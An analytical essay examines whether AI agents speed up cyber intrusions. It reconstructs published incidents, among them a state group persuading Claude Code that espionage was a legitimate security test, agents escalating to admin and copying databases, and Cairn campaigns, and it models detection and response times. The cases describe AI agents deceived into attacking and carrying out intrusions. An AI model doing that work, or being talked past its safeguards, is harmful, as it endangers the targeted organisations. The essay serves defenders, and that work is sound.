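Marcus Hutchins is the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, a ransomware worm, in 2017. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), Hutchins rejected two claims that he attributes to security vendors: that AI has brought attackers up to machine speed, and that only AI can stop them.

He begins with earlier malware that spread without needing a language model. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers, but never encrypted most of them because Hutchins had activated its kill switch. Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million systems when police took it down in January 2021, stole its victims' email and used it to send convincing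 messages to their contacts. Later versions replied to threads that the victim had left unanswered.

Hutchins then argues that outsiders overestimate AI because they don't know how much criminals had already automated. In more than a decade as a threat analyst, he has examined the source code and servers of some of the largest criminal operations. He also thinks publicity misleads people, because every attack involving AI makes the news while ordinary phishing doesn't. His example is PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack. In a video that Finch (2026) introduces in *AI malware*, Hutchins also discusses fraudulent research papers that claimed WannaCry, an older attack, was powered by AI.

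Language models are also slow. Hutchins calls generative AI "one of the slowest forms of automation", and estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. He also argues that most criminals don't want to experiment. They choose whatever is cheap and good enough, and can usually rent a finished tool that works better than anything they would build with AI.

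flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a critical reply on a security blog, lists Hutchins's remedies, all of them established: protecting and regularly changing passwords, dividing networks into separate parts, and quarantining machines automatically. Hutchins therefore doesn't object to automated containment, only to the claim that it needs AI.

The blog's author agrees with these remedies but not with the reasoning. The blog accuses Hutchins of picking the numbers that suit him, because he accepts CrowdStrike's 29-minute and 27-second figures as solid but rejects the 89% in the same announcement. The accusation is only partly fair. All three figures depend on which intrusions CrowdStrike sees, but there is more reason to doubt the 89% because it also depends on how the company decides that a group is "AI-enabled". The blog's stronger objection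 is that nobody can check what Hutchins saw on criminals' servers, just as nobody can check CrowdStrike's data. The blog also cites a case that Hutchins leaves out, in which an amateur used commercial AI tools to breach at least fourteen companies.

The two also disagree about dates. According to the blog, Hutchins points out that breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The blog replies that programmers could use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from June 2021. CrowdStrike's averages don't settle the question. The steepest fall, 63%, came between 2020 and 2021, which supports Hutchins's point, but the 2020 figure covers attackers in general and the 2021 figure covers only criminals. In the criminals-only series, the smallest fall, 14%, was the only one that came almost entirely before ChatGPT, and the largest, 40%, came in 2025. We would expect that pattern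 if AI were speeding criminals up, but also if they were getting better at stealing passwords.

### What an agent can do that a worm cannot

The obvious reply to Hutchins is that an AI agent (a language model that chooses and runs actions with tools to pursue a goal) can adapt to a network it has never seen, whereas a worm repeats a fixed method. The SQL Slammer worm illustrates both the speed and the limits of a fixed method.

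Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, using traffic recorded on several networks. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single data packet. It exploited one flaw in Microsoft's database software and didn't have to wait for a reply, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second and infected about seven machines a minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000 in all.

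Slammer spread by one fixed method that required no decisions. It couldn't infect a machine whose owner had installed Microsoft's fix, which had been available for about six months. An intruder who wants a particular company's customer records usually faces machines that don't all share one flaw, and has to find out which accounts and connections lead to the data. In most intrusions, a person has made the decisions this requires.

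Comparing AI agents with worms can mislead, because an agent is replacing a person. In an invented example, an intruder in an unfamiliar network has to make 12 decisions before the first lateral move, at two minutes each, and the commands take five minutes to run. Breakout takes 12 × 2 + 5 = 29 minutes. An agent that needs ten seconds for each decision and runs the same commands takes 7 minutes. A prepared script makes no decisions and takes 5 minutes, provided the network is what its author expected. The agent is slower than the script, as Hutchins says, but about four times as fast as the person.

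Cases of this kind have begun to appear. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports one that Sam Rubin of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, described in August 2026. An attacker using an agent-based system had exploited 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in one organisation within ten hours. That average of one every 12 minutes is very slow for a worm, but Rubin estimated that people would have needed a couple of weeks. Although this is one vendor's account of an unfinished investigation, it shows a kind of speed that a fixed program could not easily have produced.

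Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) claims that agents already automate operations "at machine speed and global scale". SANS supports a similar view with a test in which an automated tool gained full administrative rights in about 60 seconds, which it compares with a human benchmark of 60 to 79 minutes. The comparison is loose because the benchmark measures the time taken to move to another machine rather than to gain administrative rights, the tool ran on a test network rather than a company's, and the criminals behind the 79-minute average were already using scripts.

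Hutchins's history therefore shows that speed alone isn't evidence of AI. If anything, the fastest breakouts are the least likely to involve an AI agent making choices. An agent that took ten seconds per decision could make only two in a 27-second breakout, so a prepared script is more likely. The reply shows that AI could shorten breakouts in unfamiliar networks, where scripts fail and people need time to think. Neither side has shown how much AI has affected the average breakout time so far.

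Slammer is also evidence against reading Hutchins to mean that nothing much has changed and defenders can carry on as before. Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded in 2003 that defences against fast worms had to be automatic, long before anyone proposed building them with language models.

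### Is breakout time obsolete?

In February 2026 Meyers called breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed". On 1 September George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told the company's conference in Las Vegas, "When attacker has inference speed, there is no breakout time." Inference speed is how fast an AI model turns an input into an output. Kurtz was speaking weeks after the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and he called the incident a watershed.

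Taken literally, Kurtz's claim is false, because an agent needs time for every step, and even Slammer took several seconds to get from one machine to the next. IT Brew's account of the speech gives no newer measurement than the 29 minutes his company had published six months earlier. He presumably meant that the interval is becoming too short for people to respond. If so, defenders need to measure it more carefully, since software that isolates a machine in ten seconds will stop a 27-second breakout but not a five-second one.

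Cloud services give a better reason to doubt the measure. If a theft like Snarky Spider's involves no lateral movement, it has no breakout time, and the average leaves it out however fast it was. As companies keep more of their records in cloud services, the average will cover a smaller share of the thefts that matter. For thefts it leaves out, defenders have to measure the time from the first sign-in to the theft.

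## How fast have intrusions run by AI agents been?

In the published cases, AI agents have copied a database in under two minutes and found an unknown software flaw in about eleven, but have also spent 16 hours failing to break into one server. Few investigators report a breakout time, but two timelines from Sysdig, an American cloud-security company, are detailed enough to calculate one. Breakout took 6 minutes in one intrusion and just over an hour in the other, and Sysdig attributes only the slower intrusion to an AI agent.

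Confidence that an AI chose the steps depends on what the investigator could see. Anthropic could read what the attackers asked its Claude model to do. Amazon found a server where attackers had left their instructions and their agents' output. Sysdig saw only the activity in the victims' systems, and had to infer whether a person, a script or a language model controlled it.

### Hours of work for the agent, minutes for its operators

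Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

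A person chose each target and persuaded Claude that the work was a legitimate security test. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared the attack. Anthropic gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes to get from the first survey to a foothold and a look at the internal services. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to a spy, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

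Neither figure is a breakout time. The first is measured from before initial access, and the second from when Claude already has stolen passwords to sign in with. Between the two, the operators had to authorise the use of stolen passwords for lateral movement, so the breakout time depended partly on when somebody looked at the results. The minutes Anthropic reports appear to cover only the review itself. If Claude finished collecting passwords at two in the morning and the operator came back at nine, the wait would add seven hours to the breakout time, even if the review took only five minutes.

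Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. At the peak, Claude carried out several operations a second, far more than a person could type. The evidence is unusually direct because Anthropic holds the requests that the group sent to Claude, though it can't see what the group did with other tools.

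The stages still took hours. Anthropic doesn't break the time down, but errors must have accounted for some of it. Claude claimed to have passwords that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Administrator rights in eight minutes

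Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstruct an intrusion into a company's Amazon cloud account on 28 November 2025. They time it from when the intruder took working credentials from storage the victim had left open to the public. The intruder was using other identities in the account within 6 minutes, had taken over an administrator's identity by minute 8, and created a new administrator account at minute 11.

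Breakout, which here means moving to another account, therefore took about 6 minutes, roughly a fifth of CrowdStrike's average for 2025. A SOC that met the 1-10-60 targets would still have been investigating. The intruder used 19 identities in all, ran AI models at the victim's expense and briefly rented a powerful computer. The intruder lost access after 1 hour 51 minutes, 100 minutes after creating the administrator account.

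The evidence that AI was involved is indirect. Brucato and Clark point to the intruder's code, which was thoroughly commented, handled errors carefully and appeared very quickly. One script referred to an online code collection that doesn't exist. The intruder also tried to enter accounts that didn't belong to the victim, including two whose numbers were just digits in ascending or descending order. Language models often invent plausible details like these.

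These signs make it likely that a model wrote the code, but a person could have asked a chatbot for each script and decided when to run it. Brucato and Clark believe the intruder also used AI to make decisions during the attack. But their title calls the intrusion "AI-assisted", and in May 2026 Sysdig described a later case as the first it had captured in which an agent directed the attack. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* states that the attacker deployed language models within seconds of getting the credentials, but Sysdig's timeline doesn't support this, as it has no entry between the theft and minute 6.

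### A database in two minutes, after a pause of 48

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes the later case, from 10 May 2026. The intruder got in through a flaw in a programming notebook, a web page for writing and running code, that the victim had left reachable from the internet. The intruder found cloud credentials there, used them to fetch a key to another server, and copied an internal database from that server.

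| Time (UTC) | Event | Since initial access |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the notebook | 0 |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins | 30 s |
| About 18:38:30 | Notebook session ends | About 15 min |
| 19:26:31 | First use of the stolen cloud credentials | 62 min 47 s |
| 19:30:30 | First login to another server | 66 min 46 s |
| 19:32:23 | Last part of the database copied | 68 min 39 s |

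Clark writes in his summary that the whole chain took under an hour, but his timestamps span almost 69 minutes. The much-quoted figure of under two minutes covers only the last stage, the 113 seconds after the login to the second server. Breakout took about 63 minutes if measured to the use of the stolen cloud credentials, or about 67 if measured to that login. Both times are more than twice CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals in 2025.

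Most of that time was a 48-minute pause between the end of the notebook session and the first use of the credentials. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another, although his text gives the gap as only four minutes. A person may have carried out the transfer, or may not have noticed that the first stage had finished. If the second stage had started immediately, breakout would have taken 15 to 19 minutes.

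Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a language model composed the steps during the attack:

- The intruder copied tables from an unfamiliar database, apparently guessing what they would contain.
- A note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands arranged and shortened their output in ways that suit a program reading it, and are of little use to a person.
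- Details from the output of earlier commands, such as a password, reappeared in later ones.

The guess about the database is weaker evidence than Clark suggests, because the intruder had requested a list of its tables eight seconds before copying the first one and could have read the names there. The stray note is stronger evidence. A finished script would not need a note about what to do next, and Clark argues that a person could not have typed it while sending commands from six internet addresses in quick succession. He accepts that a well-made script might show any one of the output habits, but he is convinced by seeing all of them in one short session.

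Clark claims only that an agent drove the intrusion after the initial break-in. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the final minutes, so his case is much stronger for the last 113 seconds than for the quarter of an hour in the notebook. He expects agents to reduce the work attacks require rather than make them more capable, since an attacker no longer has to write a new script for each kind of victim.

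The 113 seconds also can't be compared with the 2 to 6 hours that Claude spent on a database for GTG-1002, because the tasks were different. Claude's included finding the important accounts, judging the value of the material and writing a report, while the intruder in the Sysdig case only copied a few tables.

### Commands per minute

Some investigators report how many actions an intruder took rather than how far the intruder got. According to CrowdStrike, Vault Panda, a group it links to China, ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, an average of one every 3.2 seconds. Akamai, an internet-security company, says the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face lasted two and a half days and involved 17,600 recorded actions, an average of about one every 12 seconds.

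A person typing alone could not reach rates like these, but a script could run 1,100 commands in far less than an hour. Command rates are also a poor measure of how quickly an intrusion progresses. An agent may run 50 commands to learn what an experienced intruder would find with five, and the extra 45 don't reduce the time a defender has to respond.

In Unit 42's case, the attacker exploited about 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in ten hours. This count comes closer to measuring progress, because each one was a success of some kind, but it doesn't show when the attacker first reached a second system. The first success might have come after two minutes or two hours, and breakout may have needed only one. The count matters more for the cleanup, because the defender has to find and close every route.

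### Where 12.7 minutes went

Amazon has published a case with much finer timings, recorded on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract and record intruders. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs tens of thousands of these decoys in a network called MadPot. AWS presented the case at its annual conference on 3 December 2026, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*.

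The decoy imitated a server that offers tools to AI programs. Amazon had invented the tools, which had no public documentation, and one of them gave out fake cloud credentials. *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, an article in the Czech trade publication Computertrends, gives the fullest account of what followed. The intruder asked for the list of tools and correctly used the one for credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon afterwards opened a second connection. It then set up a way to keep its access, mapped the fictitious company's storage and user accounts, and tried five ways to extract the fake data, changing its approach after each failure.

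The visit lasted 12.7 minutes and consisted of 94 actions, with no syntax errors. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the agent was changing strategy.

Those numbers show where the time went. The visit lasted 762 seconds, and 94 actions have 93 intervals between them, so the average interval was

762 / 93 ≈ 8.2 seconds.

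About 23 of the intervals were shorter than half a second, so together they took less than 12 seconds. The other 70 took at least 750 seconds, or nearly 11 seconds each on average. If every interval had been as short as the first group, the agent would have finished within 47 seconds. Eliminating the short intervals entirely would have saved less than 2% of the total time.

The slow intervals must include both the time the model takes to decide what to do and the time the agent spends waiting for the decoy to reply, and the published figures don't separate the two. If the model accounts for nearly all of the delay, a model twice as fast would need about six and a half minutes for the same visit. Time spent waiting for replies would limit the gain on a real network, which may respond more slowly than a decoy.

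The long pauses suggest how much a setback delays an agent. Trying five ways to remove the data meant changing method four times. If each change took 30 to 68 seconds, the four together took 2 to 4.5 minutes, or between a sixth and a third of the visit. CrowdStrike reports a similar delay in a campaign against healthcare organisations in Argentina, where the attacker tried a new tactic 29 seconds after a defence had blocked the old one. Two cases can't establish a typical value, but in both an obstacle delayed the attacker by about half a minute to a minute.

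AWS has only moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. It reasons that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script, it argues, could have kept up the pace but wouldn't have known how to use the tools. The 348 milliseconds may not rule out a script, though, since a script could choose a tool by looking for a word in its description. The uneven rhythm is better evidence against a script. A script might pause because a connection has stalled, but its longest pauses would be unlikely to fall just where the approach changed.

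A decoy also makes an intruder look fast. This one supplied credentials on request, and no defender interfered. The agent moved to another account within ten seconds of receiving the credentials, but only because Amazon had left access open. The agent also didn't have to find anything valuable among thousands of real files.

Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) highlights a different figure from the same study, the 87 seconds between Amazon switching on a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit it. That was the shortest time. The median was 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024. Both figures describe how soon attackers find a new system on the internet, which happens before initial access.

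### Eleven minutes, and a day of failure

Amazon's investigation of a September 2026 campaign is more useful for judging ordinary speed because it includes the failures. The attackers ran their agents on Cairn, a free program also used for penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Amazon found a Cairn server that its operators had left open on the internet, as Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) explains. The server held the operators' instructions and the agents' output, so Amazon could tell who had chosen the steps.

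The operators had supplied a list of internet addresses belonging to universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and the goal to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. AWS describes human involvement after that as minimal. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*. Amazon links it to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the instructions, the time zone and the choice of targets.

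At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a database server that required no password. They tried one method after another, then moved on to other services on the same machine, but never gained control. IBTimes UK counts 148 actions, or one every six and a half minutes. That looks very slow compared with the honeypot's average of eight seconds, but the units may differ. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) describes them as 148 series of operations, each of which could contain many commands.

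The agents failed again at another university, this time after more than six hours. They collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, then tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, about 80 a minute, without finding one that worked.

The agents finally succeeded against an open-source program for analysing medical images. They found a flaw that nobody had publicly reported, and went from mapping the program's functions to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Defenders had no fix to install. The program's developers published a warning on 18 November and a corrected version four days later, more than two months after the attack.

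The 11 minutes exclude both taking over the machine and any lateral movement. The agents gained full control in a later session, as the IBTimes UK article explains, although its headline gives the time as 11 minutes. A human operator stepped in for one session, connected the agents to a second university's network, which was running the same program, and directed them towards other machines there. The reports don't include how long this took.

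Counting from the start of the search that found the flaw, the agents took 11 minutes to get their first result. Adding just the two failures brings the total to over 22 hours of agents' work, and the successful search made up less than 1% of that. Someone who studied only the victim's server would have seen a very fast attacker and could not have known about the previous day's work.

This persistence is partly a strength and partly a fault. Agents don't tire, so they don't give up after an hour as a tired person might. But Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at AWS, told Computertrends that the agents he sees in defensive work go deeper and deeper into tasks they can't complete and start trying absurd things. The agent that spent sixteen hours on one server may have been thorough, or it may have failed to recognize that it was stuck.

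### How fast is a typical agent?

A case is more likely to become public if it involves a startling number, such as an agent copying a database in two minutes. When an agent fails overnight, the victim usually has many rejected logins and nothing to announce. Counts that cover whole campaigns are therefore a better guide to typical performance, and a few exist for Cairn.

The security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels in October 2026. Help Net Security reports that the largest group using them had run over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against American, Japanese and Australian targets. Roughly one task in ten reached its goal. The successful tasks took just under 23 hours on average, about 125 times as long as the 11 minutes in Amazon's case.

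Even the 23-hour average leaves out the failures, which have no time to success. If they are included, the median task never succeeded. A few very fast cases would still be unsurprising in a campaign this large. If each of the roughly 110 successes had a one-in-a-hundred chance of finishing within 15 minutes, about one would be that fast, and it would probably become the best-known case.

Unit 42 found a higher success rate in another group's attacks. The group ran 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations in semiconductors, defence and civil society, and compromised at least 10 of them, according to UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes*. The two rates aren't directly comparable because NorForge counted tasks and Unit 42 counted organisations, and an organisation counts as compromised even if only one of many attempts succeeds.

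Unit 42 describes another case, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used the language model DeepSeek to pick targets and start attacks without human intervention. According to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, the system did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". It found and attacked three systems with vulnerable software, but those attacks failed. The same person was also attacking other systems by hand, and Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to those manual attacks.

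The cases with known times allow a rough comparison of breakout.

| Case | Time until another account or system | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, November 2025 | About 6 min | A person may have directed the AI |
| Sysdig, May 2026 | 63 to 67 min | Includes a pause of 48 min |
| Amazon's honeypot, 2026 | Up to 10 s after receiving credentials | The decoy gave the credentials away |
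| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Not published | People authorised lateral movement |
| Cairn at the universities, September 2026 | Not published | A person supplied the connection to the second network |

Two real intrusions are too few for an average, and one was faster than CrowdStrike's 29 minutes while the other was slower. So the published cases don't show that agents typically break out faster than other intruders. They do suggest that delays often depend less on the agent than on the person using it. In three of the five cases, someone approved the next step, supplied a connection or may have left the stolen credentials unused for a time. Attackers can remove such delays without a better model by letting the agent continue on its own, but GTG-1002's agent invented passwords, which gives them a reason not to.

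The long hours in the Cairn records are also weak evidence that agents spread slowly. Both of the agents' failures at the universities came before initial access, the point from which breakout time is measured, and NorForge's 23 hours probably include the search for a way in. An agent that takes a day to get into a network may need only minutes to spread beyond the first machine. A defender who notices the failed attempts could have hours of warning, but one who first notices the agent after it has entered should plan for something closer to Sysdig's 6 minutes, or the quarter of an hour that its May case would have taken without the pause.

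## Does a faster intruder leave defenders fewer usable detections?

A faster intruder leaves fewer usable detections unless the defender speeds up in proportion. The intruder may trigger just as many alerts, but more of them come too late for containment to take effect. Two simple models, using round, assumed numbers, illustrate how large the loss can be, but they don't estimate how often real defenders succeed. The experiments that could check these models, in which AI attackers face live detection and response, are few and recent.

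### A race between two times

The first model treats an intrusion as a race between breakout and containment. How often the defender wins depends on how breakout times vary around their average, and CrowdStrike doesn't publish that variation.

Assume that breakout times follow an exponential distribution, in which an intruder who hasn't yet broken out has the same chance of doing so in every minute. With a mean of 29 minutes, that chance is about 3.4% a minute. Half of the intruders then break out within 20 minutes, and a few take hours. If the mean is *m* and the first sign appears the moment the intruder gets in, a team with response delay *r* wins with probability

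P(*b* > *r*) = e^(−*r*/*m*),

where *b* is the breakout time and e is about 2.718. For a 60-minute delay and a 29-minute mean, the result is e^(−60/29), or about 13%.

| Response delay | Races won, mean 48 min (2024) | Races won, mean 29 min (2025) | Races won, mean 6 min (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 29% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 29 min | 55% | 37% | 1% |
| 10 min | 81% | 71% | 19% |
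| 4 min | 92% | 87% | 51% |
| 1 min | 98% | 97% | 85% |

A team that takes exactly 29 minutes to respond, the average breakout time in 2025, is still too late in 63% of intrusions. To respond before breakout in nine intrusions out of ten, it would have to act within about three minutes.

Slow teams lose the most when intruders speed up. As the mean breakout time falls from 48 to 29 minutes, the 60-minute team's share of wins drops by more than half, while the four-minute team's drops only from 92% to 87%. The four-minute team would win far less often if the average intruder broke out in about six minutes, as the one in Sysdig's November 2025 case did.

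With CrowdStrike's 84-minute mean for the year to June 2022, the exponential assumption gives 30% of breakouts taking less than half an hour, the same share the company reported. It fits the fastest cases less well. With a mean of 29 minutes, about eight in every 500 breakouts would take less than 27 seconds, but 27 seconds was the fastest CrowdStrike had recorded. Such breakouts are probably rarer than the model predicts, so very quick defending teams may do slightly better than the table suggests.

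A late first sign of the intruder hurts defenders as much as a slow response. If the first sign comes ten minutes after the intruder gets in, the four-minute team's chance of winning falls from 87% to 62%.

### Counting the detections that come in time

In the race model, the defender gets one alert and must act on it before breakout. A real intruder does many things that might raise an alert, and a team that misses the first alert can still act on a later one before the intruder reaches their goal.

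The security specialist Richard Bejtlich pointed out in a blog post, TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), that discovery becomes more likely as an intrusion spreads to more systems. In TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he accepted that an intruder who stays only briefly is harder to detect, but considered short stays good for the defence. That was reasonable when a short stay meant little damage, but an agent that can do in five minutes what used to take two hours is harder to detect and can still do as much damage.

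The second model counts the detections that come early enough. Suppose an intruder needs *K* steps to reach the goal, spaced a time *t* apart, and the defender notices each step with probability *p*. After step *i*, the intruder still needs (*K* − *i*) × *t* to finish. A detection at that step is usable only if the remaining time is at least as long as the response delay *R*, so about *K* − *R*/*t* of the steps are usable. The intruder succeeds only if the defender misses all of them:

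chance of stopping the intruder = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *R*/*t*).

If *R* is longer than the whole intrusion, no step is usable and the chance is zero.

Suppose an intrusion has 30 steps, each with a 10% chance of detection. A person who takes four minutes a step finishes in two hours. A defence team that needs 60 minutes to respond can stop that person if it detects any of the 15 steps in the first hour, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. An agent that takes ten seconds a step finishes in five minutes, before the team can respond to any detection.

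| Time per step | Response delay | Usable steps | Chance of stopping the intruder (*p* = 0.1) | Chance if each step is twice as noticeable (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 60 min | 15 | 79% | 96% |
| 10 s | 60 min | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 s | 4 min | 6 | 47% | 74% |
| 10 s | 1 min | 24 | 92% | Over 99% |

The chance of noticing at least one of the 30 steps is 96% at either speed. A SOC that tracks only how many intrusions it detects would see no change, even though its 60-minute response had gone from stopping most intruders to stopping none. To stop 79% of intruders again, the team would have to cut its response delay from 60 minutes to two and a half, the same 24-fold speedup the intruder made.

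Engineers who protect buildings have used this kind of calculation for decades. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), from the American weapons laboratory Sandia Laboratories, introduced a method for estimating whether guards could interrupt theft or sabotage in time. *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on physical protection, combines the probability of an alarm with the probability that guards have enough time left to respond. In *Path Analysis*, a Sandia training exercise, students also look for the critical detection point, the last place on a route where an alarm still leaves enough time. For a team with a four-minute delay facing the fast agent above, that point is the sixth step, one minute into the intrusion.

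In the model, speed can also replace stealth. If the defender responded instantly, an intruder would need to keep the chance of detection below about 2.3% a step to have an even chance of completing 30 steps. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the American defence research organisation CNA, reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, whose distribution of intrusion lengths matched real data. In that model, intrusions end very quickly unless the intruder is several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defender is at detecting. But an intruder who finishes in five minutes doesn't need to hide if the defender takes 60 minutes to respond.

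### Does noise make up for speed?

Fast agents may raise *p*, because an agent that scans a whole network or tries thousands of passwords is easier to notice than a careful person. Doubling *p* to 0.2 raises the four-minute team's chance of stopping the fast agent from 47% to 74%. It doesn't help the 60-minute team, because every alert still comes too late. For the four-minute team to match the 79% chance that the 60-minute team had against a person, *p* would have to be about 2.3 times its original value.

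An agent can also be noisy by taking more steps than it needs. If it takes 60 steps instead of 30, still at ten seconds each, the intrusion lasts ten minutes. The four-minute team then has 36 usable steps and a 98% chance of at least one usable detection, even with *p* at 0.1. Wasted steps help the defender more than conspicuous ones in this example, because each adds time as well as another chance of an alert. But the agent would have to take more than 360 steps before the 60-minute team could get a usable detection.

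Timing also matters, because if defenders take four minutes to respond, only detections from the first minute of the fast agent's intrusion are usable. Defenders might prevent the theft if they detect a burst of scanning at the start, but not if the first thing they detect is an equally conspicuous burst of copying at the end.

Noise is useful only if the monitoring software recognises it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a large difference between monitoring products when it used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff ran the exercise on a separate copy of the platform with the same detection systems. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, and the most capable models combined several flaws to move laterally and reach data they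 weren't authorised to see.

A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials, so *p* for the same behaviour was roughly zero with the first product and higher with the second. The exercise didn't test whether those alerts would have come in time, because AISI wasn't trying to stop the agents.

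### Where the assumptions fail

The usable-detection model treats detections as independent. Real detections often succeed or fail together, because the same software monitors many steps and the same stolen account may make all of them look legitimate. Suppose half of all intrusions take place on well-monitored machines, where *p* is 0.2, and half on machines with no monitoring. The average *p* is still 0.1, but with 15 usable steps the chance of stopping an intruder is 48% instead of the 79% the model gives. Responding faster can't raise that chance above 50%, because half of the intrusions never produce an alert.

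Assuming evenly spaced steps is just as unrealistic. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson at Sandia criticised the traditional practice in physical security of adding up task times with little regard for uncertainty or for how people become less efficient over a long sequence. Intrusions by AI agents have long pauses too, such as the 48 minutes in Sysdig's May 2026 case. If the ten-second agent stops for an hour after its tenth step, detections from the first ten steps become usable even for the 60-minute team, whose chance rises from zero to 65%. An hour's pause before the first step would make no difference.

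Many intruders also have more than one goal. A ransomware crew working at four minutes a step might steal the data at step 15 and encrypt the machines at step 30. A defending team with a 60-minute delay would have no usable detection before the theft but a 79% chance of preventing the encryption. Whether that counts as a success depends on which loss would hurt the company more.

The model also assumes that containment ends the intrusion, but isolating one machine may only delay an intruder who already has access to another. *Stochastic multi path vulnerability assessment*, a study of security at nuclear facilities, similarly criticises EASI for considering only one route and fixing the critical detection point in advance. When the researchers let detection vary at random, the critical point moved and the estimated chance of interruption covered a wider range.

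### Tests with nobody defending

Some of the best-known measurements of what AI agents can do inside a network come from tests without a defender. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company in 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The attacker has to break in, steal credentials, move between machines and copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

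The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and AI agents weren't penalized for triggering alerts. In the usable-detection model, this is equivalent to an infinite response delay. The results show how far an agent can get when nobody intervenes, and AISI acknowledges that they don't establish whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The ranges still lacked these features when AISI compared open and closed models in July 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences. Up to the end of October, no title on AISI's blog announced results from such a test. After running its own experiments with AI attackers, the American research organisation RAND also called for tests with active defenders in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

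### AI attackers against live defenders

A few experiments published in 2026 do include live defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacker, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in the same simulated networks with and without a defending agent. The defender, which used either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, could read logs, block addresses, change passwords and isolate machines.

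| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, 60-minute limit | 6 of 6 targets captured | None, with every machine defended | None, with every machine defended |
| 30 machines, 60-minute limit | 20 of 30 targets captured | None, with every machine defended | None, with every machine defended |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines taken in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 taken in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 taken in 4 h 45 min |
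| Military network | All taken in about 48 h over five sessions | None in 6 h 53 min | None in 4 h 39 min |

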